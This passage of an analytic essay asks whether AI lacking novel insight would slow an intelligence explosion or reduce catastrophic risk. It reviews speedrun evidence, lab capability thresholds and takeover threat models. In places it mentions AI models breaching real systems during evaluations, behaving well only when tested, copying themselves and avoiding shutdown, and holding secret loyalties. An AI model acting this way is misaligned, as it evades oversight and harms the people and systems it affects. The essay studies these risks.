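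A better test is to let AI carry out whole projects and have experts judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish how often AI would fail, and the original authors may favour their own approach, but good engineering with unacceptable research is what the no-insight hypothesis predicts.

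OpenAI describes its own systems similarly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction and says that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In the AI Futures Model's terms, such an intern increases experiment throughput but leaves most of the research taste to people. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would have to supply much more of that taste itself.

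## Takeoff models with a limit on the ideas AI can reach

In the takeoff models so far, extra AI work usually keeps helping at least a little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a case where it almost stops helping. They compare AI to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot is cheap and quickly strips the low branches, but it can't reach the high ones however long it works.

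The apples are improvements to an algorithm, such as ways to train a language model with less computation. People can find all of them, but AI can find only those below a height λ (unrelated to the λ in the growth equation). If novel insights are among the high apples, the no-insight hypothesis implies that λ is below the top of the tree. The height limit and the no-insight hypothesis are not identical, though, because Cunningham and Shetty call an improvement low if AI can find it, whether or not it is original.

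### How much AI leaves unfound

The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

share left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

- λ is AI's reach. If heights run evenly from 0 to 1, it is also the share of improvements that AI can find.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts of money that go to people and to AI.
- r_H and r_A are how fast each unit of that money finds improvements within reach.

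The part multiplied by λ represents the low improvements, which people and AI both look for, and the part multiplied by 1 − λ represents the high ones, which only people can find.

Suppose AI can reach 60% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money, so that λ = 0.6, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1.

| Spending on AI | Spending on people | Improvements left |
|---|---|---|
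| 2.6 | 0 | 44% |
| 5.2 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 77% |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 0 | 9.2 | 40% |

AI achieves far more than people do with the first 2.6 units. Giving AI another 2.6 units adds only four percentage points, while giving them to people instead adds ten. People working alone catch up with AI working alone at about 9.2 units each, and are ahead beyond that.

### Why each new model gives a one-time jump

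A company that wants the most improvement for its money should start with AI and switch to people when the next unit of spending on either would find the same amount. AI finds r_A times the low improvements that are left, and people find r_H times everything that is left. Setting the two equal gives the switching point:

AI spending at the switch = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

In the example this is ln(13.5), or about 2.6. From then on, people find nearly 10% of what is left for each unit spent on them, the same rate as before AI arrived. AI has moved the company ahead without changing how fast it advances afterwards.

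Suppose the company then spends five more units on people, and the share left falls to 27%. If a new AI model comes out with λ = 0.7 and the company spends enough on it to find nearly everything in its reach, the share left drops to 18%. Spending on people instead would have taken 3.9 more units to get there. After this second jump, the company again progresses at the speed of its human researchers.

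Tadepalli's model gives a different result because some research tasks recur. Every new project needs code, so AI that can write code helps with every project. In the apple-picking model, a discovery such as a better learning rate is made only once. Real research includes both kinds of work. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves out how AI speeds up human researchers. They expect AI working on its own to matter more in the long run, but aren't sure which matters more now.

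Their model also needs more than one number to describe how much an algorithm has been improved. An algorithm that only people have worked on still has plenty of easy improvements for AI to find, while an equally efficient one that AI has already worked on may have almost none. So one run of an AI agent (a model working on its own with tools) might achieve as much on a problem as a week of human labour, but two runs would not achieve as much as two weeks.

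### When the jumps keep getting bigger

If the algorithm being improved is the one that produces AI, each improvement can also extend the next model's reach. Cunningham and Shetty assume that every generation finds all the improvements within its reach. Tadepalli criticises this assumption because it treats AI labour as unlimited. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that, once enough improvements have been found to build a useful AI, the next generation's reach rises in proportion to the total share found so far.

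Let k be how much the next model's reach rises for each unit of improvements found, and f(λ) be how densely improvements are packed at the height AI has just reached. If reach rises by a small amount, AI finds f(λ) times that amount in new improvements, and these raise the next model's reach by k × f(λ) times the original rise. Progress therefore sustains itself without further human work if:

k × f(λ) > 1

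Suppose reach has just risen from 0.60 to 0.65. If k × f(λ) stays at 0.8, the next rises are 0.04, 0.032 and so on, and reach never gets past 0.85. If it stays at 1.2, the next rises are 0.06, 0.072 and so on, and the fifth takes AI past the top of the human range.

The condition is harder to meet if people have already found some of the improvements within AI's reach. If they have found half, 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the jumps shrink. This reduction doesn't apply above the human range, because nobody has found any of those improvements yet. In this model, AI could therefore stall just short of human reach even if it would accelerate beyond it. Human discoveries would still help AI get past that point, because they also raise the next model's reach.

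So a software intelligence explosion could still happen if AI's reach is limited, but it would depend on whether enough easy improvements remain to give AI access to the harder ones. Nobody has measured that. Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of their model as just a proof of concept.

Their model also treats every improvement as independent of the others, although a new idea often creates easy follow-up work. For example, when somebody invents a new way to train networks, AI can tune the method's settings. Human insights would then keep creating work that AI without insight could do, so it would remain useful for as long as people kept having ideas.

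### Deep and shallow ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of who finds which improvements comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. METR (2026) used Claude Code to help rate how obvious each step was and identify where the idea came from.

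The best-known human contribution is Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters as it learns). In October 2024, it cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so it counts as a novel insight. Contestants were still having deep ideas in 2026, when one invented a new attention mechanism.

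Yet deep ideas account for little of the total speed-up. METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow and moderate changes and only about 1.5 to deep ones. When the changes are grouped by origin, ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and inventions by 1.6. A contestant with no original ideas could have made most of this progress, but only because other researchers had already published so many good ideas.

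The contestants gradually used up that supply. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR later estimated that an invented change took people about eight times as much work per 1% of speed-up as an imported one, not counting the work of first coming up with the imported idea.

By April 2026, AI systems shared credit for four records. One system replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and another combined two operations on the chip to avoid storing intermediate results. A third found that one of the code's settings had had no effect for months, which no human had noticed. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate and found no inventions.

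Four records are far too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. If each recent record had a one in three chance of being an invention, the chance of finding none among four would be 20%. METR also doesn't know how much the human co-contributors directed the AI systems or how many attempts failed.

### AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and a week of work

Other AI systems have improved algorithms that experts had already worked on. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs, made an important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

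These gains are useful but limited. If the routine took up a tenth of the training time, for example, making it 23% faster would save just under 2% of the total, and making it infinitely fast would save only 10%.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and tests each change for about five minutes. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he said they were not "novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". Most were adjustments to numerical settings. Some only changed the random seed (the number that determines the run's random choices), which suggests part of the gain was luck.

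A large gain doesn't require a deep idea either. Cunningham and Shetty mention a 142-fold AI speed-up that came from replacing ordinary Python with calls to a standard mathematical library. They see the same pattern outside AI research, in Tao's remark that AI has been good at solving the easiest Erdős problems.

The paper says in one place that an agent in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem, and in another that it could contribute around a month. It calls the second figure a "very loose reading of the evidence" and doesn't explain why the two differ.

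A cost study METR (2026) published in July suggests that even a week may be too high for the speedrun. METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had spent around 140 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%. Partly on that basis, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March.

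The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%. METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value only below that budget. For Opus 4.8 the horizon was $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | Human hours for the same money |
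|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | Less than 1 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 22 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 96 |

The horizon changes so much with the assumed cost of human work that the exact figure is unreliable. But even the highest estimate is about two and a half working weeks, well short of a month. The March code already contained some improvements by AI, which the apple-picking model predicts would make further AI work less productive.

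The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data. He rejected several others, such as freezing part of the network just before the end of training, because they were brittle tricks for reaching this exact target.

One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of the AI company researchers Forethought interviewed thought the opposite about their own work. The difference makes sense because a full speedrun attempt takes under two minutes, while a convincing experiment on a leading model may take weeks. A lack of insight should therefore hold AI back more in the speedrun than at an AI company.

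### Telling a jump from a lasting acceleration

One-time jumps can look like an acceleration if they come often enough. Suppose people improve an algorithm by 1% a week, and a new AI model arrives every ten weeks and adds a further 5%. Progress then averages about 1.5% a week, 50% faster than without AI. It stays at that pace as long as each new model can improve the algorithm further than the last one could, and falls back to 1% when new models no longer can. The overall speed of progress therefore can't show whether AI's contribution will last.

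Giving a single model larger and larger budgets is more informative. When METR did this, the newer models kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the one before. The curves fit the prediction of sharply diminishing returns better than they fit a fixed ceiling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, gives two more reasons why AI might cause only a "growth spurt". AI may improve only one part of a larger process, so that the other parts limit how fast the whole can improve, as in Benjamin Jones's model. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

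The paper also roughly estimates whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. It measures ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April works out at 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

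The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average may be further below the threshold. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise in the return. If one of the two doublings had come in the last four points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold. The paper reports ample evidence that the return has been increasing, and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

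OpenAI's use of computing also suggests that AI's contribution does not run out quickly. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If its agents had run out of useful improvements, OpenAI would presumably have stopped increasing that share. But much of that computing may support human researchers rather than agents working alone, and new models arrived during the six months.

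*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts the apple-picking model among the best evidence against acceleration. But in a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

### How quickly AI's reach is rising

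The apple-picking model predicts only a modest contribution from AI if λ stays well below 1, but λ may be rising quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that the best models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints, but a year later AI agents were setting records.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

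The company later tested 18 models without internet access. By then the human record was 2,600 steps. If the rules were the same, people had overtaken AI again, as the apple-picking model would predict, though they may have used AI to do it. The models started from a version that took 3,290 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result, from which one can calculate how much of the gap to the human record it closed:

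| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Opus 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap in a day as Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 doubled its first day's gain over the following week, so it had not run out of improvements after one day. But these are each model's best results, and a typical run may have done worse.

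In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly compared AI models with human experts on P-Zero Research's benchmark of eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and Claude Opus 4.8 coded and ran them, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

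Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster trend continues and also applies to research at AI companies, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Model moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

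But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. In the apple-picking model, AI that finds the same improvements sooner has a higher r_A, while AI that finds improvements it previously could not has a higher λ. The benchmark can't separate the two cleanly, because a faster researcher also gets further in 40 hours. Still, the results look more like a rapid rise in r_A than in λ.

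The apple-picking model also predicts that AI will do best on short problems, where easy improvements remain. AI could therefore beat experts within 40 hours of computing and still be limited in the ideas it can reach. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so their results may overstate AI's progress in research taste. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did, and might have done better with an equal budget.

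None of the agents in Prime Intellect's later test invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect reports that the changes that worked all resembled ones in the published literature, yet Fable 5 closed four fifths of the gap to the human record. AI's reach can therefore grow considerably without novel insight, at least where people have already published enough ideas to draw on. If AI research is like this contest, a lack of novel insight might do little to slow progress over the next few years, but it would matter more as fewer unused ideas remained.

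## Which routes to catastrophe require invention

A slower takeoff would not necessarily make AI much safer, because some routes to catastrophe use only things that people already know how to do. The main routes differ in how much new science they need:

| Route | Does AI have to invent anything? | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse with known methods | No | Expertise for unskilled attackers, or more attacks at once |
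| Misuse with novel weapons | Usually, unless a human expert has the idea | Ideas, or faster work on a human's ideas |
| AI takeover with existing technology | No | Hacking, persuasion, money and large numbers of copies |
| AI takeover with new technology | Yes | Something that people have no defence against |
| Seizure of power by people with AI help | No | Obedient replacements for soldiers and officials |
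| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Work good enough that institutions stop needing people |

Under the strict definition, a secret weapon would not count as a novel insight, because no outside expert would come to rely on it. But the risk depends on whether AI could have an idea good enough for experts to rely on, whether or not anyone publishes it.

A route that needs no invention may still be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Governments have some experience with known diseases, and companies with known kinds of cyberattack, so an attack by known means could kill a great many people without coming close to ending humanity. New technology matters most in the worst cases, where the victims have no defence ready. If AI cannot produce novel insight, the risk of extinction should therefore fall by a larger proportion than the risk of smaller disasters.

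### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if, in Anthropic's summary, it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

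Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, describes newer wording that requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapons project. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it changes whether an AI with no ideas of its own could meet the threshold. Such an AI might have met the old wording by making a team of experts much faster, but it could hardly replace the best specialists without supplying some of their ideas.

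A model can stay below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and still be a serious help to people trying to make them. In its June 2026 safety report, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, though it was much less sure than it had been about earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

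In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. (Mythos is the version of each model with looser safeguards, which Anthropic gives only to approved users.)

The November tests come close to testing the no-insight hypothesis directly. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

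However, no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated minor variations on existing work, which is the poor-judge version of the hypothesis. The low feasibility scores are harder to interpret, because two working days is very little time for anyone to plan a difficult project.

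thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on exercises with human participants. Such exercises are slow and involve few people, so they could easily miss a model that has a good idea only occasionally. One good idea would be enough for a new weapon.

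Attackers also need more than an idea for a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that they still need access to laboratories and sensitive materials, although this barrier is not absolute. It applies to both known and novel weapons, and better ideas from AI don't remove it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of levels. A High capability would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A Critical capability could open up a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a way of causing severe harm that has no close parallel in the past. Under the framework, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

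These general descriptions suggest that Critical requires invention, but the detailed criteria are looser:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or produces a known or novel biological threat with no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel strategies when given only a goal |
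| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In each area, a model could reach the Critical level without a novel insight. It could produce a known biological threat by itself, find unknown flaws in many systems, or speed up AI research fivefold through better execution. A newly discovered software flaw may be very dangerous, but it is a single fact, like a newly measured melting point, and doesn't count as a novel insight unless the method of finding it is also new.

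OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. This matches the first of the two Critical criteria for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not need to show that Astra could devise novel strategies to classify it as Critical. A forecaster who waits for AI to become inventive before worrying about cyberattacks would therefore have missed the point at which OpenAI became most concerned.

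The levels are also not estimates of existential risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a sensible threshold for a company, but humanity has recovered from far worse. The wording may also change soon. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

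### Carlsmith's six premises

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, whereas in an AI takeover the AI itself acts against its developers' intentions. The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of a takeover is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the route into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

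| Premise | Probability | Does it need novel insight? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | No, if it is highly capable at hacking or persuasion, for example |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | No, though inventive AI would be more tempting |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks unintended power than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive | 40% | No |
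| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | No, but invention would help most here |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Within premise 1, only his definition of advanced capability could have required invention. It says the AI must outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. An AI that had never had a scientific idea could therefore qualify if it were better than any human at hacking and negotiation. Strategy is less clear, because beating the best strategists might take new strategies,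 and AlphaGo's strategies were arguably novel insights.

Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose. He wanted conditions that any dangerous system would have to meet, so he expected that some systems meeting them would not be very threatening. He prefers a higher threshold, which is machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. Reaching that threshold would require inventive AI, but he doesn't think a system has to reach it to be dangerous.

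Carlsmith's 65% estimate is also cautious for a definition this loose. He supports it with Cotra's model, Metaculus forecasts of human-level AI, and a survey of experts about machines that can do every task, which mostly concern more demanding milestones than his. If AI without insight would satisfy his definition, such AI could arrive earlier than this evidence suggests.

The other two properties in premise 1 don't need insight either. Planning means choosing actions using a model of their consequences, and Carlsmith counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, as doing this. Strategic awareness means understanding, about as well as a person does, what would happen if, for example, the AI obtained more computing power or people tried to switch it off. An AI can learn this from ordinary text.

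On premise 2, he compares advanced AI to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and willing to work for food and entertainment. People would find it very hard not to use the chimpanzees, even knowing that they might seize power if they got the chance. Some of the temptation comes from inventions, such as vaccines and cures for cancer. The rest comes from winning elections, making money and beating military rivals, which might require only clever execution.

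Premise 3 depends on how well developers can control an AI's goals and predict what it will do in situations they did not test. Carlsmith worries that an AI could behave well in tests because it knows what its testers are looking for. That requires understanding people, and remembering what people have written about testing AI would help. AI's ability to have original ideas affects this premise mainly through its effect on safety research.

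Premise 4 now has small examples. The Free Press Journal reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Carlsmith calls incidents like these "warning shots". They caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and AI companies discovered their own models' involvement, but they are evidence that AI can do unauthorised harm with familiar techniques.

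That leaves premise 5, where a lack of insight could make the largest difference. To disempower nearly everyone for good, AI has to overcome people who are trying to stop it. An AI would need only known techniques to copy itself onto an unknown number of computers, and it would then be hard to eradicate. But people would still control the power stations and the armies. Their position would be much worse if the AI had a weapon or technology that nobody understood.

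Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI has one. He also rejects the idea that the danger depends on a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion, so his estimate would still hold if a lack of insight prevented both. A slower takeoff would give people longer to react to warning shots, but he doubts this would be enough. For example, developers might train an AI not to tell lies they can detect, and mistake the result for honesty.

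If AI without insight were only half as likely to get from a trillion dollars of damage to total disempowerment, premise 5 would fall to 20% and the overall risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. A 30% chance that AI lacks insight would give a weighted average of about 4.4%. Bringing the estimate for uninventive AI below 0.5% would require putting premise 5 under 4%, which means being very confident that AI can't disempower humanity with existing technology.

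### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the much stronger claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would be able to pursue its goals whatever people did.

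Superintelligence requires invention, since having new scientific ideas is one of the tasks at which it would surpass every human. They also explain why people would lose partly by appealing to invention. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have prepared for Spanish guns because they didn't know such a weapon was possible.

If AI never had novel insights, there would be no superintelligence of this kind and the book's conclusion would not follow, though people might still not be safe. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI gathers money, computing power and human helpers by familiar means such as hacking before it develops technology that people can't counter. Those early steps could happen without any invention by AI. But an AI limited to them would have to win against people who understood its methods, and the book gives much less reason to be certain that it would.

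Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive or give a probability for each step, so they offer no figure to adjust. Someone who accepts their argument and doubts that current methods will lead to inventive AI should expect the danger to come later, after people find better methods.

### The forecasting tournament and its follow-up

Professional forecasters have estimated the risk from AI without specifying a route to catastrophe. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the main risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median AI expert gave 12% and the median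 superforecaster 2.1%.

Both groups thus considered the smaller disaster at least four times as likely as extinction. We would expect this gap if AI could cause great harm with known means but would need something new to kill everyone. The gap is only weak evidence for that view, because the smaller disaster includes extinction and so would be more likely under almost any theory.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, made up of experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussing their reasons, neither group had moved much towards the other.

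The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that these abilities vary widely in difficulty. Starting a new copy when somebody deactivates an old one is fairly easy, but breaking into secured private computing clusters would take a team of human engineers. Neither requires a new scientific idea, so AI could pass this test without being able to produce novel insight.

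The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises this result. The thousand-year question covers more outcomes, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. A temporary lack of insight would therefore be a good reason to move from the concerned group's view towards the sceptics' for this century, but not to disagree with either group about the next thousand years.

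The questions didn't specify whether AI could invent things. A sceptic may have given 0.12% partly because he doubted that AI would be inventive, so lowering his estimate further for that reason would count the doubt twice.

### Coups and gradual disempowerment

The remaining routes in the table need no hostile AI. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* examines how leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. It identifies three risk factors: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

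The analysis assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Some of this would probably require novel insight, but most of the argument doesn't depend on it. A leader who tries to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. An AI that follows orders as competently as an ordinary soldier or official removes that obstacle without needing novel insight.

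Exclusive access depends more on invention. If AI can't produce new weapons or strategies, a group that controls the best AI has an advantage mainly in speed and numbers. Rivals with enough computing power might match that advantage, but they would have a harder time matching a weapon they had never heard of.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across the economy, culture and the state even "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people may find it harder to use their remaining influence to regain what they lost.

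Gradual loss of control requires very little of AI beyond competence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies catastrophic risks by features such as intent and competence, and lists the AI's competence in this route as "variable". In the paper's version, AI takes over the jobs that people can earn a living from, until they can't afford basic necessities.

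*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still depended on people, the process could stop too. This might happen if AI couldn't produce novel insight and human researchers also ran out of ideas. AI's lack of insight might also leave the people who supply new ideas with some bargaining power, but that would protect only a small minority, since most people don't earn their living by having novel insights.

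The two arguments about power explain how a catastrophe could happen without estimating how likely it is. Of the estimates and arguments about catastrophe, only some give a number, and none gives a separate number for AI without insight:

| Estimate or argument | Probability of catastrophe | Depends on inventive AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5% by 2070, later more than 10% | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Yes, by definition |
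| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100: 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Not specified |
| Follow-up study, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100: 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) | Not specified |
| Forethought on coups | None | Partly, because it assumes AI that surpasses experts in weapons development |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | No |

### An example with invented numbers

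Nobody has published separate figures for the two kinds of route, so this example uses hypothetical ones. Suppose that if AI can have novel insights, routes using known means carry a 4% risk of existential catastrophe and routes needing invention carry 6%. Assume for simplicity that the routes don't overlap, so the total is 10%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AI lacks insight throughout the dangerous period, meaning the years in which it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and people have not yet made it safe. In that case the second group of routes carries no risk. The total is:

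4% + 0.7 × 6% = 8.2%

Allowing for AI without insight therefore lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points, a little under a fifth of the total. Even if AI were certain to lack insight, a 4% risk would remain. The result depends heavily on how the 10% is divided. If known means accounted for 1% and invention for 9%, the total would fall to 7.3%, but if known means accounted for 9% and invention for 1%, it would fall only to 9.7%.

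The example also uses a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI never supplies a dangerous idea. Under the low-rate version, in which AI rarely has insights, many copies might still come up with a dangerous one. If the routes that need invention then carried a 1% risk, the total risk would be 8.5%.

The cut is smaller again if AI lacks insight only at first. Let s be the share of the invention-dependent risk that people avoid for good because AI became inventive late. Then:

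total risk = 4% + 6% × (1 − 0.3 × s)

| Share of invention-dependent risk avoided for good (s) | Total risk |
|---|---|
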